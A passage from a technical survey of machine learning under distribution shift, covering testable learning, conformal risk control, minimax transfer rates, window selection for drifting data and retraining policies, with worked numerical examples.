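The earlier threshold classifiers show how this is possible. P is uniform on [0, 1], Q is uniform on [0.5, 1.5], and the same threshold determines the labels in both. Suppose the source labels show that this threshold is between 0.79 and 0.81. A classifier with any threshold in that range can be wrong only on inputs in the range, which make up about 2% of target inputs. The algorithm can therefore certify that the error is at most about 2%, even though half of Q lies outside the range of P. If 30% of target inputs fell between 0.79 and 0.81, it would reject.

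For many linear classifiers in high dimensions, this approach needs too many examples. A more general test uses moments, which are averages of products of input variables:

1. Estimate all moments up to a fixed degree on the target inputs, and reject if any differs noticeably from its value on P.
2. Otherwise, fit the low-degree polynomial that best predicts the source labels (1 or −1), and use its sign as the classifier.

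The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If P and Q have the same moments, polynomials that are close on P are also close on Q. The theorem requires the true rule to lie everywhere between two low-degree polynomials that are close on P. Those two polynomials are then also close on Q, where the true rule still lies between them, and the fitted polynomial stays close to all three. With 100 variables, there are already 4.6 million moments up to degree four.

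Klivans and colleagues found efficient algorithms for several classes, given the right source distribution. Here d is the number of input variables, O hides constant factors, and "random signs" means each variable is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

| Class of rules | Inputs from P | One rule fits all labels? | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, boundary through the origin | Log-concave, such as Gaussian | Not required | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
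| Linear | Gaussian | Required | d^O(log(1/ε)) |
| Linear | Gaussian or random signs | Not required | d^O(1/ε²), up to logarithms |
| Decision trees of size s | Random signs | Not required | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

Intersections of linear classifiers and shallow logical formulas also have such algorithms. "Efficient" means polynomial time in d for a fixed ε, which can still be impractically slow. With 100 variables and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, the second row gives about 40,000 steps and the third gives 10²⁰⁰. For convex sets, every TDS algorithm needs time exponential in d, whereas ordinary learning needs time exponential in only about √d.

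Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extended the approach to neural networks that predict a number. Their test computes a short list of features from both samples and rejects if the average products of these features differ too much between P and Q. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, the method takes polynomial time if the source inputs and labels are bounded and the source inputs also satisfy a condition on their tails. For deeper networks with general activation functions, the time is exponential in 1/ε, and the exponent roughly doubles with each layer. The method is still far from being able to certify the large networks now in use.

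Real labels seldom follow any rule in the class perfectly, so the certified error usually includes λ, the smallest total error that a single classifier in the class has on P and Q. The standard goal is a guarantee of λ + opt + ε, where opt is the lowest source error in the class. Stavropoulos (2026) points out in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* that this guarantee is weak even when P and Q are identical. λ is then twice opt, so if the best rule has 10% error, the guarantee is 30% plus ε.

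To remove opt, Stavropoulos requires a classifier h whose disagreement with each rule f on target inputs is at most err_P(f) + ε. For the f that attains λ, this gives

err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(f) + ε + err_Q(f) = λ + ε

The guarantee in the example improves to 20% plus ε.

Completeness guarantees acceptance only when the inputs have not changed at all, so an algorithm can satisfy it and still reject too often to be useful. Suppose a variable is standard normal under P, but one target input in a million has the value 1,000. The variable's fourth moment rises from 3 to about a million and the moment test rejects, although this change can raise the error rate by at most one in a million. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) presents algorithms that accept whenever the total variation distance between P and Q is at most of order ε. This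 distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. The algorithms remove outliers, then check only that no low-degree polynomial is much larger on Q than on P.

Goel and colleagues also give algorithms for PQ learning, in which the classifier can abstain on individual inputs. It must abstain on at most a fraction ε of inputs from P and misclassify at most a fraction ε of inputs from Q. The fraction of Q it abstains on is at most the total variation distance plus ε, so a hospital with some unfamiliar patients could still use it for the others. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that without assumptions about P, TDS learning is as hard as PQ learning, which researchers believe is intractable even for linear classifiers. An efficient algorithm for linear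 classifiers exists if the learner can request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the target data.

### Controlling risk with sets of labels

Until a model recovers, it can output a set of likely labels instead of one. Conformal risk control uses labelled calibration examples to choose the size of these sets so that the expected loss is at most a chosen level α. The loss might be 1 when the set misses the right label and 0 otherwise. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) extends the method to shifts by multiplying each source loss by its importance weight.

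Let n be the number of calibration examples, m the number of candidate settings for the size of the sets, and W the largest weight. For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss on Q is at most

α + W · [ √(ln(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n ln(2m))) ]

plus a term that shrinks exponentially as n grows. The theorem also requires one setting that is known to keep the target risk below α by some margin. With 10,000 examples and 100 settings, the second term is 1.8 percentage points without shift and 16 points when W is 9, as for the urban customers in the earlier example. Bringing it back to 1.8 points would take 810,000 examples.

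This extra term allows for losses that may rise as the label sets grow, such as those that penalise large sets. For losses that can only fall as the sets grow, *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that weighting keeps the expected loss at or below α with no extra term. Both guarantees are averages over possible calibration sets, so the risk with a particular calibration set may exceed the guaranteed level.

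Both guarantees also assume that the weights are known exactly. With estimated weights, the weighted risk can be wrong by as much as the average absolute error of the weights on P. If that error is 0.2, a setting that appears to have a 10% risk may have a 30% risk. Aldirawi and colleagues leave a full guarantee for estimated weights to future work. For cases where the true weights have no upper limit, *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) proposes learning weights capped at a chosen maximum. The cap makes the estimates more stable but gives too little weight to the source examples that are most typical of Q.

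## How many labelled examples from the new distribution are needed?

Monitoring can show that a model needs repair, but the repair is most reliable with labels from Q. Suppose the distribution shifts once, from P to Q, and then stays at Q. Engineers have n_P labelled examples from before the shift and collect n_Q afterwards. The number of new labels they need depends on how informative the old ones still are about Q. If new labels arrive at a steady rate, that number determines the recovery time. For example, collecting 10,000 labels at 1,000 a day takes ten days.

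Theorists usually answer with a minimax rate, which describes how fast this quantity falls as examples accumulate:

min over methods of max over pairs (P, Q) of E[excess risk on Q]

The maximum is over all pairs of distributions that meet stated conditions, such as covariate shift. Proving a rate requires an upper bound, which shows that some method does at least this well on every such pair, and a lower bound, which shows that every method does at least this badly on some pair. If the rate is 1/√n, halving the excess risk takes four times as many examples. Rates leave out constant factors, so a number of examples calculated with the constants set to 1 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

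### When only the inputs change

Under covariate shift the old labels are still correct, but a method that relies on nearby examples can use them only if there are old inputs close to the new ones. Kpotufe and Martinet measure this with the *transfer exponent* κ, the smallest number for which some constant C > 0 satisfies

P(B) ≥ C · Q(B) · r^κ

for every ball B of radius r around a target input, where the largest possible distance between inputs is 1. If κ = 2 and C = 1, a ball of radius 0.1 may hold a share of the old inputs 100 times smaller than its share of the new ones.

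The rate also depends on how hard the task is. Let d be the number of dimensions in which the target inputs vary. The smoothness β, between 0 and 1, limits how quickly the probability of a label can change between nearby inputs, and β = 1 means that the change is at most proportional to the distance. The margin parameter α describes how rare near-ties are: the share of target inputs whose label probability is within t of 50% is at most proportional to t^α. If the target inputs are spread fairly evenly, the minimax rate is

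excess risk ≈ N^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)), with N = n_P^((2β+d)/(2β+d+κ)) + n_Q

N is the effective sample size, the number of new examples that would give the same rate without any old ones. With β = 1 and d = 2, a million old examples contribute the following amounts to N.

| κ | Example | A million old examples count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No input is more than, say, 10 times commoner under Q | 1,000,000 new ones |
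| 1 | Old inputs vary in one more dimension than new ones | 63,000 |
| 2 | Two more dimensions | 10,000 |
| 4 | Four more dimensions | 1,000 |
| ∞ | Some new inputs have no old ones near them | 1 |

For any finite κ, the excess risk falls to zero as old data accumulate, even if n_Q = 0, but it may fall slowly. With κ = 2 and α = 0, halving it takes 64 times as many old examples, but only 16 times as many new ones. The new labels mainly determine the excess risk once there are more of them than the number in the last column. If κ = 0, that number is the number of old examples.

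The exponent κ depends on the direction of transfer. A model can transfer from a broad collection of inputs to a narrow one inside it, but κ is infinite in the other direction. The divergence of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues is the same in both directions and can overstate the difficulty of transfer. For example, if P fills a cube and Q covers a flat slice through it, the divergence for linear classifiers is large, but κ is only 1.

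Unlabelled target inputs do not improve the rate, since the lower bound holds even for a learner that knows both input distributions exactly. But they help the learner decide which inputs to label. Kpotufe and Martinet analyse a procedure in which the learner looks at the 2k nearest neighbours of each new input, for a range of values of k, and requests a label if fewer than k of those neighbours already have one. The procedure comes within logarithmic factors of the minimax rate without knowing κ, β or α. With a million old examples, d = 2 and κ = 2, it will probably request no labels if there are fewer than about 1,000 new inputs. Between 1,000 and 10,000, it may request labels that add little.

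### When the class of models is fixed

A nearest-neighbour rule learns nothing about a region where it has no labels, but a restricted class of models can carry information from one region to another. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, therefore define a transfer exponent for a given class. It is the smallest ρ for which some constant C satisfies, for every model h in the class,

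(excess risk of h on Q)^ρ ≤ C · (excess risk of h on P)

Excess risk here is relative to the best model in the class. In the earlier example of threshold classifiers, suppose P is uniform on [0, 1], Q is uniform on [0.5, 1.5] and the true threshold is 0.8. Every threshold's excess risk on Q is at most 3.5 times its excess risk on P, so ρ = 1, and old examples reduce the excess risk at the same rate as new ones. κ is infinite because half of the new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones. The divergence bound cannot fall below 0.5, however many examples there are.

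ρ is larger when old inputs are scarce near the decision boundary. If their density falls to zero in proportion to the distance from the true threshold, ρ is 2, and an excess risk of 1% on P may mean about 10% on Q. ρ can also be below 1, for example when old inputs crowd around the boundary. Each old example is then worth more than a new one.

Let V be the VC dimension of the class. With no assumption about label noise, the minimax rate for ρ ≥ 1 is, up to logarithms,

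min{ (V/n_P)^(1/(2ρ)), (V/n_Q)^(1/2) }

With V = 10, ρ = 2 and a million old examples, the old term is 0.056. The new term is lower once there are more than about 3,200 new labels. Because each term depends on only one sample, training on the more informative sample alone could achieve this rate, but that requires knowing which sample it is. Hanneke and Kpotufe avoid this requirement by choosing, among the models that fit the new data almost as well as possible, the one that fits the old data best.

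They also show how to keep costs down when old and new labels have different prices. The learner buys both kinds in rounds, doubling the budget each time. It can stop when the new labels are enough by themselves, or when all the classifiers that fit the old data well agree on nearly all of a large set of unlabelled new inputs. The total cost is close to that of buying only the more economical kind, provided the same classifier is best on P and Q.

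### When the labels change

Concept shift makes the old labels themselves less informative. Cai and Wei (2019), in *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification*, study a mild form of it. Old and new inputs cover the same region with similar density, and the likelier label for each input stays the same, but its probability changes. One of their examples is a survey in which many untrained workers and a few experts label the same kinds of items. Let η_P(x) and η_Q(x) be the probabilities that input x has label 1. The relative signal exponent γ limits how much weaker the old signal can be:

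|η_P(x) − ½| ≥ C · |η_Q(x) − ½|^γ

The minimax rate has the same form as under covariate shift, with a different effective sample size:

excess risk ≈ N^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)), with N = n_P^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d)) + n_Q

With β = 1, d = 2 and γ = 2, the exponent on n_P is (2 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. A million old examples therefore count as 1,000,000^(2/3) = 10,000 new ones. The table covers several values of γ and shows the weakest old signal that the condition allows, with C = 1, for an input whose label is 1 with probability 60% under Q.

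| γ | Old probability of label 1 | A million old examples count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82% | 100,000,000 new ones |
| 1 | 60% | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 51% | 10,000 |
| 4 | 50.01% | 250 |

Suppose γ = 2 and engineers add 10,000 new labels, which doubles N to 20,000. Doubling N with old data instead would take another 1.8 million examples. If α = 0, though, doubling N lowers the excess risk only from 0.10 to 0.084. Cai and Wei reach the minimax rate with a weighted vote among nearest neighbours. With these sample sizes, the 7,071 nearest old examples and the 70 nearest new ones vote on each input, and each old example's vote has about a twelfth of the weight of a new one's. A further version chooses the weights from the data. It does not require γ or β, and its rate is worse by only a logarithmic factor.

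The results above don't cover shifts that change which label is more likely, as when a new tax law makes a common kind of return non-compliant. Hanneke and Kpotufe extend their bound to this case for a fixed class of models. Let g be the excess risk on Q of the best model for P. The bound is then the smaller of (a) g plus a term that shrinks as n_P grows and (b) a term that shrinks as n_Q grows. A method that uses only old data is therefore left with an excess risk of g, however large n_P is. If g is 5 percentage points and V = 10, about 4,000 new labels are enough to do better than any amount of old data.

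### When two samples are better than one

If the best rate is that of the better sample, there is little reason to combine them. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2026), in *Help Me Help You*, show that this is true for some problems but not for others. Let ε_P be the excess risk on P that the old sample can guarantee, and ε_Q the excess risk on Q that the new sample can guarantee. In the *weak transfer* regime, the best guarantee on Q is the smaller of

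- ε_Q, and
- the largest excess risk on Q of any model whose excess risk on P is at most ε_P.

In the *strong transfer* regime, the learner can do better by applying both limits to the same model. The guarantee is then roughly the largest excess risk on Q among models whose excess risk is at most ε_P on P and at most ε_Q on Q.

Their example has two input variables, x₁ and x₂, and an output equal to x₁ plus noise. The two variables are always equal in the old data and independent in the new data. The predictor must have the form c·x₁ or c·x₂. The old data cannot distinguish the two forms, and using x₂ gives an excess squared error of at least 1 on Q. If the few new examples guarantee an excess of at most 0.1 on Q, and the many old ones guarantee at most 0.0001 on P, then the better of the two samples guarantees only 0.1 on Q. Using both guarantees 0.0001 on Q, because the new data rule out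 c·x₂ and the old data then determine c precisely. A few photographs of waterbirds on land could likewise rule out models that rely on the background.

Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove that this gain disappears when both the loss and the class of models are convex, as in ordinary linear regression. A class is convex if any weighted average of two of its models is also in the class. If the learner may use any combination w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, it can learn from the old data only that the weights add up to 1. It has to learn how to divide that total from the new data, so the excess risk falls at the rate for new data, no matter how many old examples there are.

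### Regression under covariate shift

Two newer papers give rates for predicting a number instead of a class. Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, consider old inputs that vary in D dimensions and new ones that lie within a distance s of a smooth d-dimensional surface. One person's handwriting, for example, varies less than a large collection of digits from many people. The effective sample size is

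N = n_P^((2β+d)/(2β+D)) + n_Q

which agrees with Kpotufe and Martinet's formula if κ = D − d. The form of the rate depends on whether s is below or above N^(−1/(2β+d)):

| Distance from the surface | Squared error at a given target input |
|---|---|
| s well below the threshold | N^(−2β/(2β+d)) |
| s well above the threshold | (n_P + n_Q · s^(−(D−d)))^(−2β/(2β+D)) |

With β = 1, d = 2, D = 4, a million old examples and 10,000 new ones, N is 20,000 and the threshold is 0.084. When s is below the threshold, the error is about 0.007, the same as if the new inputs lay exactly on the surface. At s = 0.2, each new example counts as 25 old ones and the error is about 0.009. The result also covers functions smoother than β = 1, for which the error falls faster as examples are added.

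Wang and colleagues still add the contributions of the two samples, so combining them can improve only the constant. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, finds cases where their contributions multiply. Let p and q be the densities of old and new inputs. Let a be the upper limit of the exponents t for which the average of p(X)^(−t) over new inputs is finite, and let b be the same limit for q. A small a means that new inputs often fall where old ones are rare. Let r = 2β/(2β+d). If a and b are both above r or both below it, the rate is the better of

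n_P^(−min(a, r)) and n_Q^(−min(b, r))

If r lies strictly between a and b, and n_Q lies between n_P and n_P^(a/b), the rate is instead

n_P^(−a(r−b)/(a−b)) · n_Q^(−b(a−r)/(a−b))

Suppose β = 1 and d = 1, so r = 2/3, and the inputs follow exponential distributions with mean ½ under P and mean 1 under Q. Then a = ½ and b = 1, and the combined rate is (n_P · n_Q)^(−1/3), ignoring logarithms. A million old examples alone give a squared error of 0.0010 and 10,000 new ones alone give 0.0022, but together they give 0.0005. Combining them helps because old examples are denser for inputs below about 5.3 and new ones are denser above that. Only 0.5% of new inputs lie above 5.3, but the old data are so sparse there that this region accounts for much of the error.

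This result is consistent with the theorem about convex classes, even though squared loss and the class of smooth functions are both convex. That theorem compares guarantees that depend only on a model's overall excess risk on each distribution, whereas Zamolodtchikov also uses information about where each sample is dense. Hanneke and Kpotufe say it is unclear whether their theory gives the right rates for nonparametric problems. Zamolodtchikov's result requires the probability of each small ball to be roughly proportional to the density at its centre, a restrictive condition that excludes even normal distributions.

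### When pooling old and new data does harm

The simplest way to use both samples is pooling, which means training on all the examples as if they came from one distribution. Pooling reduces random error but biases the model towards P. *CTRL Your Shift* (Jain, Bansak and colleagues, 2025) analyses this trade-off for datasets from many places, including data from a Swiss programme that predicts whether asylum seekers will find work in different locations. Pooling reduces the excess risk when it lowers variance by more than the error the shift adds.

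A simple calculation shows when the better choice changes. Suppose we are estimating an employment rate whose true value in the new place is 50%, and the old data contain 4,000 records. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points. The square of this error is the excess risk under squared loss.

| Old employment rate | New records | Error, new data only | Error, pooled |
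|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50 | 7.1 | 5.0 |
| 55% | 200 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 50 | 7.1 | 9.9 |

Pooling the old and new records reduces the error only in the first row. In the second row the shift is no larger, but there are enough new records that adding the old ones increases the error. So a team that is right to pool its data just after a shift may need to stop a few weeks later. In the first row, giving the old records less weight would lower the error to about 4.1 points, which is better than either column, but choosing the right weight requires knowing roughly how large the shift is.

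Jain and colleagues' method fits one model to the pooled data, then fits a correction for each place using data from places where the pooled model makes similar errors. To predict educational attainment in Alaska, for example, it combined a national model with a correction based on Alaska, Hawaii, Montana and North Carolina. The method had lower errors than the alternatives in their tests on five large datasets.

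Other common methods can fail too. One is to train one model on the old data and another on the new, then keep whichever does better on held-out new labels. Suppose the right answer for some input is "yes" 52% of the time on both distributions, and old data are unlimited, so the old model correctly predicts "yes". With 100 new labels for training and 100 for validation, "no" will be in the majority in both sets about one time in ten, and the learner will then discard the better model. Fine-tuning can fail in the opposite way, by keeping the model too close to predictors that were good on P but are all bad on Q. Hanneke and Kpotufe avoid both problems by looking for models that are close to the best on both the old and the new data. If there are none, they choose the model that fits the old data best among those that do well on the new data. Up to constants, this is never worse than using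 new data alone, and it reaches the faster rate in the strong regime. The procedure is easy to compute for linear regression, but for most other models it remains theoretical.

### What the rates imply for large networks

These theorems do not predict how many labels a large network needs. With β = 1, α = 0 and d = 100, a million new examples give an excess risk of about 0.87, which is too large to be useful for an error rate, and a photograph has far more than 100 pixels. Similarly, the rates for fixed classes are informative only if n_Q is much larger than V, but large networks can fit every label in their training sets, including wrong ones.

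If the new inputs lie near a surface of few dimensions, new data become far more useful, but in theory old data then have almost no value. With β = 1, d = 2 and D = 100, the formula of Wang and colleagues makes a million old examples worth about two new ones. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that image models trained on more photographs needed far fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on drawings. Those models probably learned features from photographs that also apply to drawings. In the rates under covariate shift, old examples help only if they are close to the new ones, and Hanneke and Kpotufe note that their theory does not capture structure shared by several tasks. Their theory also assumes a single loss and a single source, but classifiers usually train on a substitute for the error rate, and web-scale collections mix many sources.

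The fixed-class theory applies more directly to fine-tuning that freezes the lower layers of a network and retrains the top. Hanneke and Kpotufe point out that this amounts to choosing from a smaller class of models, selected using the old data. For a linear top layer on 2,000 features, V is 2,001, so the worst-case rate falls to 0.1 at about 200,000 new labels. Real tasks may need far fewer, but only measured fine-tuning curves can show whether they do. The theorem about convex classes also does not rule out a gain from combining old and new data in a network, because the average of two networks is generally not a network of the same size.

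## How closely can a learner follow a distribution that keeps changing?

After a single shift, enough new labels can bring a model as close as we like to the best one in its class, but this isn't possible when the distribution keeps drifting, because every example starts to go out of date as soon as it arrives. A learner can train on more examples only by including older ones, which come from distributions less like the present one. Instacart faced this tradeoff when it cut its training window to ten days.

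Helmbold and Long (1991), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples*, let the correct labelling rule change slightly at every step and asked how fast it could change if a learner had to keep its error below some level ε. Bartlett (1992) let the whole joint distribution of inputs and labels drift, which also covers changing inputs and noisy labels. Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, proved a limit on accuracy in this setting, and Long (1999), in *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment*, showed that a learner can reach that limit, up to a constant factor.

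### The best window

Suppose one labelled example arrives per step. The discrepancy between two distributions is the largest difference, over all models in the class, between a model's risks on the two. Let Δ be the largest discrepancy between one step and the next, and ν the VC dimension of the class. If a learner uses the average loss on its latest r examples to estimate a model's current risk, the estimate has two errors:

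- The statistical error comes from the limited number of examples and is about √(ν/r).
- The drift error comes from their age. An example from t steps ago comes from a distribution at most tΔ away, so this error is at most rΔ.

If every estimate is within e of the truth, the model with the lowest estimated risk has an excess risk of at most 2e. With constants dropped, then,

excess risk ≈ √(ν/r) + rΔ

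The first term falls as r grows and the second rises. They are equal when r³ = ν/Δ², so the best window is about (ν/Δ²)^(1/3) examples and the excess risk is about (νΔ)^(1/3). For ν = 10 and Δ = 0.0001:

| Window | Statistical error | Drift error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 300 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 3,000 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The exact minimum is at about 630 examples, but the sum there is 0.19, hardly lower than at 1,000.

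Because of the cube root, halving the excess risk requires drift eight times slower. Δ is the change per example, so a team can also reduce it by collecting labels faster. But collecting ten times as many labels a day lowers the excess risk only by a factor of 2.2.

Barve and Long's limit is a worst case. For any learner, even one that knows Δ, there is a sequence with steps no larger than Δ on which the excess risk is at least a constant times (νΔ)^(1/3). The error can be smaller if some model in the class is always exactly right, because the statistical error is then only about ν/r. The best window in that case is √(ν/Δ), or 316 examples here, and the statistical error and the error from drift are each about 0.03. This agrees with Helmbold and Long, who found that for some simple classes no learner can keep its error below ε if the rule moves by more than a constant times ε²/ν per step.

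A learner can also do better when the steps cancel out. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) constructs a sequence in which the labels of two small groups of inputs flip back and forth. Each step changes the distribution by Δ, but every past distribution is within Δ of the current one. With ν = 2, Δ = 0.0001 and a million examples, training on the whole history gives an excess risk of about 0.0015. A learner that assumed the steps add up would use only about 600 examples, and its excess risk could be up to about 0.12.

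### Recovery after one abrupt change

If the distribution changed once, t examples ago, and has been constant since, a window containing only those t examples has no drift error, and the excess risk is about √(ν/t). Reducing the excess risk to ε therefore takes about ν/ε² new examples. With ν = 10, that is 1,000 examples for an excess risk of 0.1, 4,000 for 0.05 and 100,000 for 0.01. At 1,000 labels a day, collecting them takes 1, 4 and 100 days, respectively.

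Old examples can still be useful at first. If the discrepancy between the old and new distributions is D, a model trained on very many old examples has an excess risk of order D. A model trained only on new examples therefore does better once it has about ν/D² of them, or 100 if D is 0.32. If D is below ε, the learner needs no new labels.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

These calculations use Δ or the date of the shift, and in practice a learner knows neither. It cannot measure how far past distributions are from the current one either, because it has only one example from the current one. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm chooses a window anyway:

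1. Start with r = 1.
2. Compare each model's error rate on the latest r examples with its error rate on the latest 2r. Let G be the largest difference over all models in the class.
3. If G is at most 4S(r), double r and go back to step 2. S(r) is an upper bound on the statistical error, roughly √(ν/r) plus an allowance for bad luck.
4. If G is larger, or if there are fewer than 2r examples, stop and train on the latest r.

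Doubling the window lowers the statistical error by about 29% and raises the drift error by at most the discrepancy between the two windows. The drift error itself is unknown, but G is a good estimate of that discrepancy because both windows contain at least r examples. If G is small, doubling cannot make the bound on the total error worse. If G is large, at least one of the latest 2r distributions differs from the current one by more than S(r). Every longer window includes that distribution, so using one can't give the learner a much better guarantee than it already has.

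Let D_r be the largest discrepancy between the current distribution and any of the latest r. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk is at most a constant times

min over r of [ √(ν/r) + D_r + √(log(log(r+1)/δ)/r) ]

Apart from the last term, which is usually small, this is what a learner could guarantee if it knew every D_r in advance. Mazzetto and Upfal also prove that no algorithm can improve on the first two terms by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Without drift, the excess risk keeps falling as the history grows.

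The constants are large, though. The bound used in the proof includes 21S(r), so with ν = 10 and a window of 1,000 it is above 2 and therefore vacuous. The threshold of 4S(r) also slows the response to an abrupt change. When t examples have arrived since the change, the latest t examples and the latest 2t differ by about D/2. If S(t) is √(ν/t), this difference exceeds the threshold only when t is above 64ν/D². For D = 0.32 and ν = 10, that is about 6,000 examples, although new data alone would do better than old data after about 100.

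Computing G can be difficult too. For classifiers, G = ½ − m, where m is the lowest error rate any classifier in the class achieves on the newest 2r examples after the labels of the newest r are flipped. Finding the classifier with the lowest error is intractable for many classes, and an approximation of G that is off by a factor of α can worsen the guarantee by a factor of about α². The theorem also assumes independent examples, which excludes most series where one day's value depends on the day before.

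Another weakness is that √(ν/r) describes the hardest case for the class, but easier data would allow a shorter window. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) removes this weakness for the simpler task of estimating how often each of many outcomes occurs. If an online shop lists 10,000 items but 100 of them make up nearly all sales, the algorithm estimates this lower complexity from the sales. It does not need to know the number of items, which may change.

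### Cheaper and more flexible windows

Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, choose how much past data to use by comparing trained models, which avoids computing a discrepancy over the whole model class. They train one model on each candidate window of recent data. A window passes if its model does not do much worse than the model trained on any shorter window, when both are tested on that shorter window's data. The method uses the longest window that passes, so a change in the data that does not hurt the trained model will not shorten the window. In a test on nurse staffing for New York emergency departments, using data from more than six months back cost twice as much as using only the previous week's. The adaptive method cost 3% to 64% less than the alternatives.

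Any window summarizes a steady trend poorly, because even its newest half lags behind. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses wavelets, which break a series into changes at different time scales. The method sets small changes to zero because they are probably noise, shrinks the others, and reconstructs the latest value from the result. With the simplest wavelets, it matches Mazzetto and Upfal's guarantee up to logarithmic factors. It also needs only one training run, whereas the doubling algorithm needs about 20 for a million examples. More complex wavelets can follow trends and did better in the paper's experiments, but their guarantee is not always as good.

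The best window also depends on the model. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a target that is a straight line plus a small wave. A linear model misses the wave, while a flexible one can learn it but needs more data. The table gives the windows and total errors from the paper's formulas for a wave of height 0.1, with constants dropped.

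| Drift per step | Linear: window | Linear: error | Flexible: window | Flexible: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 0.030 | 250 | 0.050 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 0.012 | 4,000 | 0.008 |

Under faster drift, the simpler model has the lower error even though it can never be exactly right. Capponi and colleagues therefore choose the model and the window together. On the returns of 17 groups of US shares from 1990 to 2016, their method had an R² of 0.049, measured against a forecast of zero, which was 14% better than the best fixed window. In the 1990 recession, the method scored 0.027, compared with 0.009 for the shortest fixed window, but in the 2008 crisis it barely beat a long window, with 0.041 compared with 0.039.

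### When to retrain

A deployed model's drift error can also grow between retrainings, by up to sΔ if a team retrains every s examples. In the example with a window of 1,000, retraining every 1,000 examples can add as much as 0.1 to the excess risk, and retraining every 100 at most 0.01. Retraining even more often would bring little benefit.

Many teams retrain on a fixed schedule, while others wait for a detector to raise an alarm. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) introduced ADWIN, a common detector. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values of one statistic, such as the model's errors, and compares the averages before and after many possible cut points. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older values. This takes much less computation than comparing every model in a class. But if ADWIN monitors only the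 model's errors, it can't detect that a better model has become possible while the error rate stays the same.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared such policies in 3,933 simulated runs. The main streams had 10,000 examples and began to shift halfway through, and each policy could retrain a linear classifier at most 5, 10 or 20 times. The table shows mean accuracy after the shift began for models that stayed frozen between retrainings.

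| Policy | Abrupt shift | Gradual shift | Recurring shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent error passes a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN raises an alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The error threshold wasted most of its retrainings on random fluctuations before the shift. ADWIN retrained too rarely under gradual drift, using only 30% of its retrainings. At Dasari's settings, the error rates in the two halves of a 500-example window must differ by about 17 percentage points before the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the error rises evenly by 26 points over 1,000 steps, the halves differ by only 6.5 points.

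The design favours the fixed schedule because about half of the scheduled retrainings come after a shift at the midpoint. Delays can also disrupt a schedule. When a new model was due every 500 steps but took 520 to train and deploy, every second retraining had to be skipped.

The differences nearly disappeared when the model also made a small update after every example, with all the policies, including never retraining, averaging between 77.1% and 77.4%. This is strong evidence for continual updates in simple models with immediate labels, but Dasari did not test delayed labels or neural networks.

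None of these policies considers the cost of retraining. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method to minimise a total cost, defined as α times the number of retrainings plus the sum of the error rates over all periods. The method forecasts the error rates of current and future models, and retrains if that lowers a cautious estimate of the total cost. On electricity price data, it retrained 0.1 times on average when α was 0.9 and 2.5 times when α was 0.1. ADWIN retrained once on average in both cases, at a higher total cost. The forecasting method had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, although a perfect forecast would have lowered it further on all of them.

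When shifts are abrupt, spending the training budget right after each one keeps the improved model in use for as long as possible. *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* (Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is optimal only if the expected time until the next shift decreases as the current distribution persists, as it does when seasons have a fairly regular length. If distributions that have already lasted a long time tend to last even longer, it is better to hold back some of the budget, because much of the early training would go to distributions that soon disappear. The proof assumes that the provider immediately notices each shift and has data from the new distribution, and that it follows the same spending plan after every shift.

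## How much error adds up during adaptation, and when is that acceptable?

However well a team times its retraining, its model makes extra errors while it catches up with a change. Learning theorists add these up as *regret*, a learner's total loss over a period minus the total loss of a competitor. Let f_t(x) be the loss at step t of a model with parameters x, and let x_t be the parameters that the learner uses at that step. There are three main versions of regret, which differ in the competitor:

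- *Static regret* uses the best single model for the whole period, chosen with hindsight: Σ f_t(x_t) − min over x of Σ f_t(x).
- *Dynamic regret* uses the best model at each step: Σ f_t(x_t) − Σ min over x of f_t(x).
- *Strongly adaptive regret* is the largest static regret over any stretch of τ consecutive steps, for each length τ.

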